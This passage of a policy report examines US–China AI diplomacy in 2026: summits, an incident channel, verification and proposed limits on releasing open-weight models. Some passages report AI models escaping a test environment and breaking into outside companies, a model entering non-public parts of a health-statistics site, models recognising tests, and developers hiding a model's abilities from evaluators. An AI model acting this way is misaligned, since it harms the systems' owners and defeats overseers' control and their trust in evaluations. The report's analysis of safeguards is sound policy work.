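| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
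| G20 ministers, September 2026 | Supported | Supported |

At Bletchley Park, the United States and China both accepted that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Paris, Vice-President JD Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation. The two texts that both countries supported in 2026 were mainly about spreading AI's benefits. In New Delhi, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, although it endorsed the voluntary declaration. Five meetings are too few to prove a pattern, but both governments seem most willing to sign texts that commit them to little.

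Sixteen companies, including Zhipu (now Z.AI), also promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Nobody could penalise Zhipu for missing the deadline, and according to The Next Web, it released GLM-5.2 over a year later without a framework. It has since written one with Concordia AI.

China's World AI Conference (WAIC) has become less of a meeting place for China and the West. Elon Musk and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt used to attend, but Thome finds that no Western technologist or former official of that rank came in 2026. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counted official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations.

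In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel, which assesses evidence but sets no rules, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. In February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted to approve the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel nonetheless has two American members, as well as two Chinese ones. Roytburg reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the panel, told the Security Council in September that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". The panel could give both governments the same account of the evidence, but Washington can easily dismiss findings from a panel whose members it voted against.

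China does not belong to the international network of government AI safety institutes. The network's ten founding members, in November 2024, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only one that also joined WAICO. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025, as the British and American institutes had already done. China set up a counterpart, an association of research institutions, in February 2025.

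Open-weight models offer a way around that separation. The network chose Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, for its first joint test, and every institute could have run the same weights. Chinese researchers could repeat the British and American tests of Kimi K3 and publish their results without joining the network. Both sides would then have tested the same model, even if their results differed.

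### Do models carry their makers' rules?

The best evidence that they do is about political content. The Swedish-funded study described earlier found that Chinese controls can survive in products that others build on Qwen. Webster also notes that Chinese developers build some political discipline into their models' weights.

There is much less evidence that countries that adopt Chinese models then copy Chinese law. Singapore's national AI program switched to Qwen in November 2025 as the base for its South-East Asian language model, yet Singapore belongs to the safety institutes' network and has not joined WAICO. Vietnam joined WAICO in 2026, but it had already passed an AI law that sorts systems by risk, much as the European Union does. These are only two cases, and nobody seems to have published a proper study comparing how laws changed after countries adopted Chinese models with how they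 changed in similar countries that chose American ones.

Technical standards are a more likely route for Chinese influence. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, leaves open whether WAICO will lead its members to adopt Chinese-led ones. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group that includes China and Russia, has already called on its members to coordinate AI governance rules and technical standards, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Samm Sacks, who attended the 2026 Shanghai conference, reports in DigiChina's forum that participants discussed which standards should govern interactions between AI agents from different countries. A tax office that built its systems around a Chinese standard for these interactions would find it expensive to switch.

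American companies can impose their rules on users of closed models more directly than Chinese developers can on users of open ones. The provider's terms and filters apply to every request, and the company or the US government can cut a customer off. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, European allies lost access too. Hugging Face's Clem Delangue told the Security Council that the company had defended itself with a Chinese model because the safeguards on closed American models blocked its staff. Beijing has less leverage over users of open models, and most of it comes from control over the next release.

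Importing countries can also impose rules on the exporters. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, wherever its developer is based. The developer must test the model and report serious incidents, even if it publishes the weights. China's draft export threshold is ten times as high. A Chinese model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore fall under the European rules, but its training compute alone would not make it subject to Chinese export licensing.

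### Countries that depend on free Chinese models

Suppose a software company in Jakarta has built its product on Qwen, and the United States and China then agree, without involving Indonesia in the negotiations, not to publish models above a certain level of hacking ability. The company could keep the model it has, but to get anything stronger it would have to pay for access to someone else's servers, and it could lose that access in a trade dispute. Indonesia's hospitals and banks, however, would have longer to prepare before criminals could download models above that level.

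Such countries would have grounds to complain to Beijing in particular. Guo said in October that every country has a right to the basic capabilities for independent AI development, and China has made open source part of its appeal to them. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China argues in the DigiChina forum that the lack of cheap, open American alternatives gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. A broad release threshold would reduce that influence and hurt Moonshot and Alibaba. Beijing could more easily defend a narrow threshold, especially if it offered other governments supervised access to the models it withheld.

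China's support for other countries' independence also has limits. Johanna Costigan, writing in the same forum, points to Taiwan, which is developing its own language model from local government data and minority languages to reduce its dependence on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

### Developers outside an agreement

A US–China agreement wouldn't bind Mistral in France, the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi or the Swiss universities that published the Apertus model. These developers don't need to start from scratch, because any laboratory with enough chips and skill could train Kimi K3.1 Pro further, as Moonshot did with K3.

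An agreement could still be useful even if outsiders eventually broke the limit. If the best outside developer were nine months behind the Chinese companies and both powers banned publication, a dangerous ability would stay out of free circulation for about nine months longer. Added to a capability lag of three to seven months, that would more than double the time defenders have. Outsiders might take longer, since they would no longer have new Chinese models to learn from. But they would have more to gain from publishing, because the first to do so would attract the users Moonshot and Alibaba had to turn away.

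Washington can put more pressure on these developers than Beijing can, because most of them train on American chips and it can attach conditions to export licences. But it can't easily take back chips they already have, and European governments that lost access to Anthropic's models in June may resent further pressure and prefer to be consulted. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said after the G20 meeting that attacks by rogue AI models would require governments to coordinate closely. Few organisations outside the two countries can afford to train a model near the frontier, so Washington and Beijing could negotiate with those organisations' governments before setting a limit.

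## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, to hold a dialogue on AI risk, and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. American officials also describe an understanding about the role of humans in other military decisions, but China's account does not include it. None of these promises is a treaty or limits what a company may train or publish. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned or the channel for incident warnings works yet.

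### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve safety. The Chinese government listed the talks among several areas for dialogue and cooperation but did not state their purpose. Neither side set a date. Before the meeting, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the leaders would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but neither government announced such a pledge.

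The talks took place in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. Chhabra later joined Anthropic and spoke for it in the Senate. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese team. The two teams issued no joint statement and never met again.

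The American team wanted to talk about the risks of advanced models and China's misuse of AI. It had told reporters in advance that US limits on selling technology to China were not negotiable, but the Chinese team objected to those limits. On the day of the talks, the Biden administration also raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors, which is unlikely to have helped. With an American election less than six months away, neither government had much reason to put effort into a second round.

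Biden and Xi still reached one substantive agreement. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter aisafetychina, attributes this agreement to the Geneva talks, but the link is hard to confirm. China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in July over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so much of the working-level contact had stopped when the leaders reached their agreement.

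The Lima commitment is also narrow, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a document that called for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. If an AI system mistook a satellite launch for an attack and left a president six minutes to respond, both countries would still be keeping their Lima commitment, because a human would decide. The commitment didn't require a change in American policy, which already kept a human in the loop, and China had shown no public sign of wanting to let a machine decide.

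### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments held no further formal talks on AI risk for two years. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue, and in February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks, according to aisafetychina.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days after he left, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented the summit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry, but apparently did not mention the AI dialogue. Trump often says that beating China matters most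 in AI, so the White House may not have wanted to advertise talks.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, and said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. The Chinese announcement did not include this aim and referred in general terms to promoting AI's development and improving its governance.

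Bessent's aim comes closer to mentioning open weights than anything else in the published record of these talks, and it is the one Chinese negotiators have most reason to resist. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that week that AI security should not become a justification for restricting open-source models. She was not speaking for the government, but Chinese companies and officials have invested a good deal in openness.

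The official accounts describe only an agreement to talk, although some websites reported in May and June that the two countries had signed an AI safety pact. Bessent thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but by late July officials were still settling the dates for a meeting in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

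### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contains only one sentence about AI. A few days later, China's Ministry of Commerce said this was the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, which had reached their eighth round (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel.

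Putting AI into the trade talks has an advantage over the Geneva arrangement because He Lifeng and Bessent are senior and already meet regularly. But neither the US Treasury nor China's trade negotiators test models, and a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could now interrupt the AI talks as well. The tariff truce expires in January 2027.

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. That night the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). On 26 September the Chinese government published its own list of eight outcomes, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces. AI is seventh on the Chinese list. The table shows the two governments' wording side by side.

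| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

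The American wording describes a dialogue that already exists, while the Chinese wording describes an agreement to create one. A meeting in October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. The governments also differ over whether they agreed on a name for the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz. China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of term (CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026)).

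Using two terms is harmless as long as everyone understands them to mean the same thing. But a later American administration that dropped Trump's usage could read "SI incidents" literally and conclude that the channel covers only systems far more capable than people.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi added that the presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). But neither government's text on the dialogue mentions testing, inspection, a slowdown or the publication of model weights.

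Separately from its eight points, the Chinese government said that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but it could be useful after an accident with an autonomous weapon, because officers on the two sides would need to reach each other within minutes.

### What would count as an incident?

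Neither government has publicly explained the incident channel's purpose in detail. In the fullest account, Bessent said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents a government should report, or how the other should respond to a warning.

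A case from June 2026 shows why the threshold matters. During internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a website that reports statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese health ministry's system instead, Chinese security officials might have mistaken the intrusion for an American operation. A quick message from Washington could have prevented that if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and told the US government, and if Beijing had believed the explanation. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for such a warning and could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

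Open-weight models don't fit Bessent's description well, because their developers can't see how people use them. If someone used a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro to attack an American hospital, Beijing would probably hear about it from Washington. Washington could still use the channel, but it would be complaining or asking for help, and the two governments would first have to decide whether such an attack counts as a Chinese incident.

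### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, he wanted it to cover testing before release and ways of keeping human judgment in command of the technology. China's summary of the September agreement included neither subject.

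Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and both spoke of AI in general terms afterwards. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", then said "we didn't get into the definition". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It doesn't present this as something the two men agreed, and it doesn't mention guardrails. It does report that they decided to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could include AI.

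The understanding about military decisions comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. As AsiaOne reported, he put it in three ways:

- humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions";
- nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These are quite different promises. Suppose a general orders an attack by 200 drones that choose their own targets. The order would satisfy the third version, and might satisfy the second, depending on whether each strike counts as a major action. It would break the first, because the drones would decide whom to strike.

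The narrowest reading of the understanding is the most likely. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve every target. The broad reading would go well beyond that. Both countries had also declined to join 35 others in a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026. Bessent may have been speaking loosely. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

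### Did the dialogue meet in November?

Nobody has publicly established that the new US–China dialogue on AI has met. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department in charge (华尔街见闻), which suggests that the foreign ministry does not run the dialogue. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date.

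The two governments may regard the Shenzhen summit itself as the November exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) called it a "new Shenzhen dialogue". If so, the exchange was a conversation between two presidents who did not define their main term. Officials could also have met quietly during the summit or later in the month. But when Bessent listed the trip's achievements on CNBC, the AI item he stressed was the military understanding, and the Chinese account of the summit doesn't mention a session of the dialogue.

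The incident channel is equally uncertain. In November, Bessent said the governments were still setting it up. They could announce that it had opened without revealing a telephone number or an officer's name, which they might have good reasons to keep private.

### What binds, and what anyone could check

All of these are political commitments. Neither government has published a signed text that creates legal obligations, the US Senate has not voted on any of them, and either president could abandon them without breaking a law. They can still affect behaviour if breaking them would be embarrassing, which depends on whether anyone would find out. The table lists what would reveal a breach.

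| Promise | What would show that it was kept | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government talks (November 2023) | A meeting | One, in Geneva in May 2024 |
| Human control of nuclear use (November 2024) | Nothing visible from outside | No agreed way to check it |
| Government dialogue (May 2026) | A meeting | One, in New York in September |
| Next exchange in or by November (September 2026) | A meeting with named participants | Unclear |
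| Incident channel (September 2026) | A contact office on each side and a successful test | Unclear |
| Memorandum between the armed forces (September 2026) | A signed text | Not known to be complete |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November 2026) | Depends on a definition | No definition |
| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Little visible from outside | Known only from the American side |

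Outsiders can check only promises to meet and communicate. The two promises on weapons cover much more important behaviour, but each government would have to trust that the other was complying.

### Is this procedure without substance?

Sceptics have a good deal of evidence. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals in the May summit and expected later meetings to manage tensions without resolving the core disputes. Some Chinese scholars at Fudan University's AI governance centre had the same worry. In *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), they asked whether the governments could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation.

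The slow pace of talks also supports the sceptics. In the three years after Woodside, officials from the two countries held only two confirmed sessions on AI. Over the same period, the best open-weight models went from far behind the closed ones to a few months behind. The promises also require little that either government wasn't already willing to do.

Mutual suspicion may explain some of this. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, and predicted that it would tighten its controls anyway. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit. Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged in Shenzhen, but the dispute over those controls stayed unresolved (Ng, 2026).

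The usual reply is that rivals need working contacts before they can agree on anything difficult. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, makes this case and calls for Washington and Beijing to form a habit of talking before they need it. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an attempt to make the relationship's stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

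This reply is right about simple declarations but not about technical questions. Leaders can make a simple declaration without much of a channel, as Biden and Xi did when they agreed on nuclear weapons at a time when the AI dialogue had stopped and China had suspended arms control talks. But specialists would have to meet several times and compare cases to agree on which incidents deserve a warning, or whether a test of hacking ability is meaningful. Two sessions in three years, one of them attached to a round of tariff talks, are not enough for that.

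An agreement that only sets up a channel can still be much more concrete than this one. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum in June 1963 that routed their hotline cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. The line opened ten weeks later. In early December 2026, ten weeks after the Washington summit, neither government had said who would answer a warning about AI. Defining an AI incident is harder than laying out a telegraph circuit, but naming an office to answer warnings is no harder.

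A working line is also of little use if one side won't answer. China cut off several military contacts in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary, although the two ministries had a direct telephone link. Beijing tends to treat contact as a reward for good relations, while American officials want it most when relations are bad. The AI channel will help in a crisis only if China treats it differently, and the two governments could test this by using it for minor incidents first.

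## Which agreements that need little verification have been proposed?

Most published proposals would have the United States and China exchange information about AI risks without limiting what their companies build. These need almost no verification because neither government would promise much. A rule delaying the publication of dangerous open-weight models would probably reduce more risk and be nearly as easy to check, but hardly anyone has developed one into a treaty term. Proposals to slow or stop the development of stronger AI would all eventually require someone to check what happens inside the laboratories.

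### Sharing methods without making a deal

Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Each government would make its own companies' AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. Officials and researchers would meet to describe new threats and compare ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading an operator's control. The Americans would bring longer experience of technical safety research, and the Chinese four years' experience of making companies register and test their models.

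This arrangement would involve no promises for either side to break, but officials could still exaggerate how much they were doing. Sheehan thinks a long technical conversation often exposes such exaggeration. A team that has tested whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test can describe what went wrong on the first few attempts, which a team that has only read about the problem probably can't do. The Americans would learn what their counterparts understand, but not what a Chinese company would do when a launch is running late.

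Sharing safety techniques could also help the recipient build something harmful. To test whether a model can design a pathogen, for example, a tester has to know how to draw that ability out of it. Sheehan would weigh how much each technique improves safety against how much it adds to capability, and would want even an adversary to adopt one that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would be arguing over guesses.

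Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, also for Carnegie, draws a more usable line between what the two sides could share and what they would withhold. They could explain how they organise red teams, the groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but would not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or the specialised biological knowledge they feed into models. Helping a rival in this way has a Cold War precedent. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that Washington cooperated with Moscow on permissive action links, a technology for keeping control over nuclear weapons, because a safer Soviet arsenal made Americans safer too.

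*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), from Brookings, another American think tank, makes a narrower proposal. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to exchange findings on a short list of risks: hacking, weapons, and failures such as defective code in critical infrastructure. The two governments would not trade concessions. The proposal is modeled on the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each president affirmed a policy that his government already wanted for its own reasons. Both sides would reveal their test methods and some of their results. A false result would be hard to spot unless it concerned an open-weight model that the other side could test itself.

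MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to restrict open models. Others would go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants an agreement that places some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI, and the industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the governments to define red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and stolen models. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that such terms can come only after the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. They are probably right that Beijing would see broad pressure on open models as an attempt to hold its companies back. But their agenda leaves out the subject that requires the least trust, because publishing a model is the behaviour that outsiders can check most easily.

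Chinese experts have made similar suggestions. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, Xiao Qian calls for joint discussions of testing and better communication about major incidents. Sun Chenghao wants the two countries to promote a system of AI risk tiers that many other governments could accept. Their centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with Brookings since October 2019. The Americans could also learn from the Chinese. Singer reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks had produced results similar to Anthropic's own.

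It is less clear which officials could run an exchange. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. The US testing office, CAISI, has the expertise to evaluate models but can't stop a release, and in June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. China's counterpart is a network that doesn't test models itself, although some of its member institutions do. The analysis suggests starting with nuclear, biological and chemical risks, because Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure make hacking an awkward subject. American officials have relevant experience, having tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret environment since April 2024.

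An exchange could still matter despite its modest terms, because in the two-country game described earlier, a government that comes to fear a disaster more has a stronger reason to hold back, even without a treaty. But if the evidence changes neither government's mind, both will carry on racing. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough.

### Warnings modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement

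During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships shadowed one another and sometimes collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow. It barred crews from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks and required warnings before dangerous exercises. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships and needed no inspectors, because a captain could see a breach from the bridge. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, it stayed in place with Russia after the Soviet Union dissolved.

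Several researchers have proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a body that would define AI incidents, share routine information about them, set procedures for notification, and review each case afterwards. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* gives examples of events that should trigger a warning, such as an autonomous system malfunctioning, a non-state group stealing a frontier model's weights, or a compromised AI system attacking critical infrastructure. China's 2025 national emergency plan already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, so Chinese officials have their own reasons to define the term.

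An article on the legal site Lawfare describes a hypothetical American drone that loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea. An American officer would tell the Chinese military that nobody had ordered the drone's actions. The message would reveal that the drone had failed, and perhaps how, but that would be a small loss if it prevented Chinese forces from treating the drone as the start of an attack.

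Cheating would be easier to hide with AI than at sea. Both crews see a near-collision, but when an AI agent escapes from a laboratory, perhaps only its developer knows. A government that kept quiet would be found out only if the victim noticed the intrusion and traced it. It could also describe a deliberate attack as a malfunction, though that would become less believable if the "accidents" kept hitting targets useful to that government. Officials who go through a year's cases together can see a pattern that no single message would show, which is a good reason to copy the annual review as well as the warnings.

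China and the United States have tried this at sea, with poor results. Their 1998 agreement on maritime consultation was "evidently inadequate" to deal with a confrontation over an American surveillance ship, according to FAS (2009). The Naval Institute article says later US–China understandings already contain the mechanisms that made the Soviet agreement work. The two countries do not seem to be in the habit of using them. But according to IAPS, such dialogues do last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit in practical ways.

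Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with "selective sharing", including discussion of incidents that are already public, and adding duties later, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). This easier start would not require either side to reveal secrets. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel, so these proposals are now mainly relevant to how officials should use it.

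### Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists

Bessent's stated aim for the talks, keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, has Chinese support. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) calls this perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation and suggests starting with AI-enabled hacking and biological misuse. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the aim is appealing because it moves the conversation away from military rivalry and towards a shared enemy, and because it doesn't constrain either state.

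For closed models, a joint practice could be fairly simple. Each government would require its companies to protect their weights from theft, check who buys access, and shut down resellers. The two police forces could share the names of suspects, though this would reveal something about how they investigate. Each could still go easy on criminals who attack only the other country. The victims would eventually see that stolen or resold access kept coming from the same place, but tracing it takes time.

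A company can't keep a model from criminals after publishing its weights. An agreement limited to closed models would fall mainly on American companies, while one that covered open-weight models would fall mainly on Chinese ones. Each government can therefore easily support the version that mainly burdens the other country's companies. An agreement that both could defend at home would have to cover both the theft and the publication of model weights.

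### A release threshold as a treaty term

The closest thing to a published plan for open weights relies on hosting companies. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that a neutral standards body write tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that authorised auditors apply them to all models, open and closed. American cloud providers, GitHub and Hugging Face would have to confirm that a foreign open model had passed before hosting it. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

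This rule would be easy to police, since anyone can see what Hugging Face hosts, and for open models it would reveal nothing that isn't already public. But a model that failed would still be available from a Chinese site or a file-sharing network. Most businesses would probably avoid it, while criminals would download it anyway, so the rule would protect American customers better than it would protect victims of attacks.

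A treaty could apply to the developer instead. The table sketches one version, which neither government has proposed.

| Question | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Any model that passes an agreed test of dangerous hacking or biological ability, with its safeguards removed |
| What may the developer not do? | Publish the weights. It may still use the model and sell filtered access |
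| For how long? | Until 12 months after the first closed model with the same hacking ability went on sale. Longer for biology |
| What would American companies do in return? | Run the same tests on closed models before release, protect their weights, and warn Chinese hospitals and utilities about the flaws their models find |

The delay matters most because it would give defenders about five to nine more months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 23 October 2026, so no company could publish the weights of an equally capable model before late October 2027. By the estimates given earlier, an open-weight model would otherwise match Astra between late January and late May 2027. Moonshot or Alibaba would lose some users in the meantime but could still sell access to their models.

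Governments would find a threshold based on size easier to apply than a test of ability, and China's draft export rules include two size thresholds. But size is a poor guide to danger. A test of ability is easier to cheat, because developers can train their models to fail the questions if they are public. Each side could write half of the questions and keep them secret until a model was ready, which would also make it harder for either side to rig the test.

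A company that ignored the rule would be caught almost at once, when the weights appeared online. A more careful company could publish a model whose full ability appeared only after fine-tuning, or pass the weights to a partner abroad to publish. Testers can check for hidden ability by fine-tuning the model, and the treaty could hold developers responsible for weights they pass on.

China's strongest complaint would be that the rule targets its companies' business while American companies carry on as before. That is true of a threshold alone, which is why the last row of the table adds matched testing. American companies would have to show what their closed models can do before selling them, perhaps by having an institute in a third country test them. Beijing would get the warning it wants, but Washington might be reluctant to disclose software flaws that its spies could use. A weaker version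 might limit the warnings to flaws in software that hospitals and utilities in both countries use.

### Red lines for AI systems and for weapons

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed limits on AI systems themselves. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua, have signed its statements, according to Asia Society. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed that no AI system should:

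- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

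The line on cyberattacks soon became outdated. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Since then, the company's newest models have compromised the hardened British network without help. If the line is read literally, as a limit on what a system is able to do, leading American models have crossed it or come very close. If two governments adopted the list today, they would need to rewrite that item as a rule about use or release, or order OpenAI to withdraw its products.

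A developer could also cross any of these lines in private. Its government would find out only from the developer's own tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Supporters can reasonably answer that a common list is useful even before it can be enforced, because the governments would then know what to look for.

Concordia AI's framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory would make such a list more practical by adding "yellow lines" that give early warning. If governments adapted it, each side might tell the other when one of its models crosses a yellow line, and stop deployment when a model crosses a red one. A yellow-line notice would reveal that a company was close to something powerful, so each government would be tempted to delay sending one.

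Sun's essay in the Tsinghua collection starts from the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons. Sun would ask Britain, France and Russia to make the same promise, and would then extend it to other strategic weapons, after unofficial talks about which to include. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and would instead have experts divide a nuclear decision into steps, from the first radar signal to the launch order, and look for the risk in each. This could address the weakness of the existing promise, which covers only the last step. It would also require the US and Chinese militaries to discuss how they make nuclear decisions, and neither could check what the other said.

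### Talking about the speed of development

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 that urged the US government to support international efforts to "pace the frontier", or deliberately slow the automated development of AI. The letter didn't explain how. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank close to the Democratic Party, suggests how governments might begin. It came out in September, shortly before the first AI session of the trade talks, and sets out five results to aim for:

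- an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
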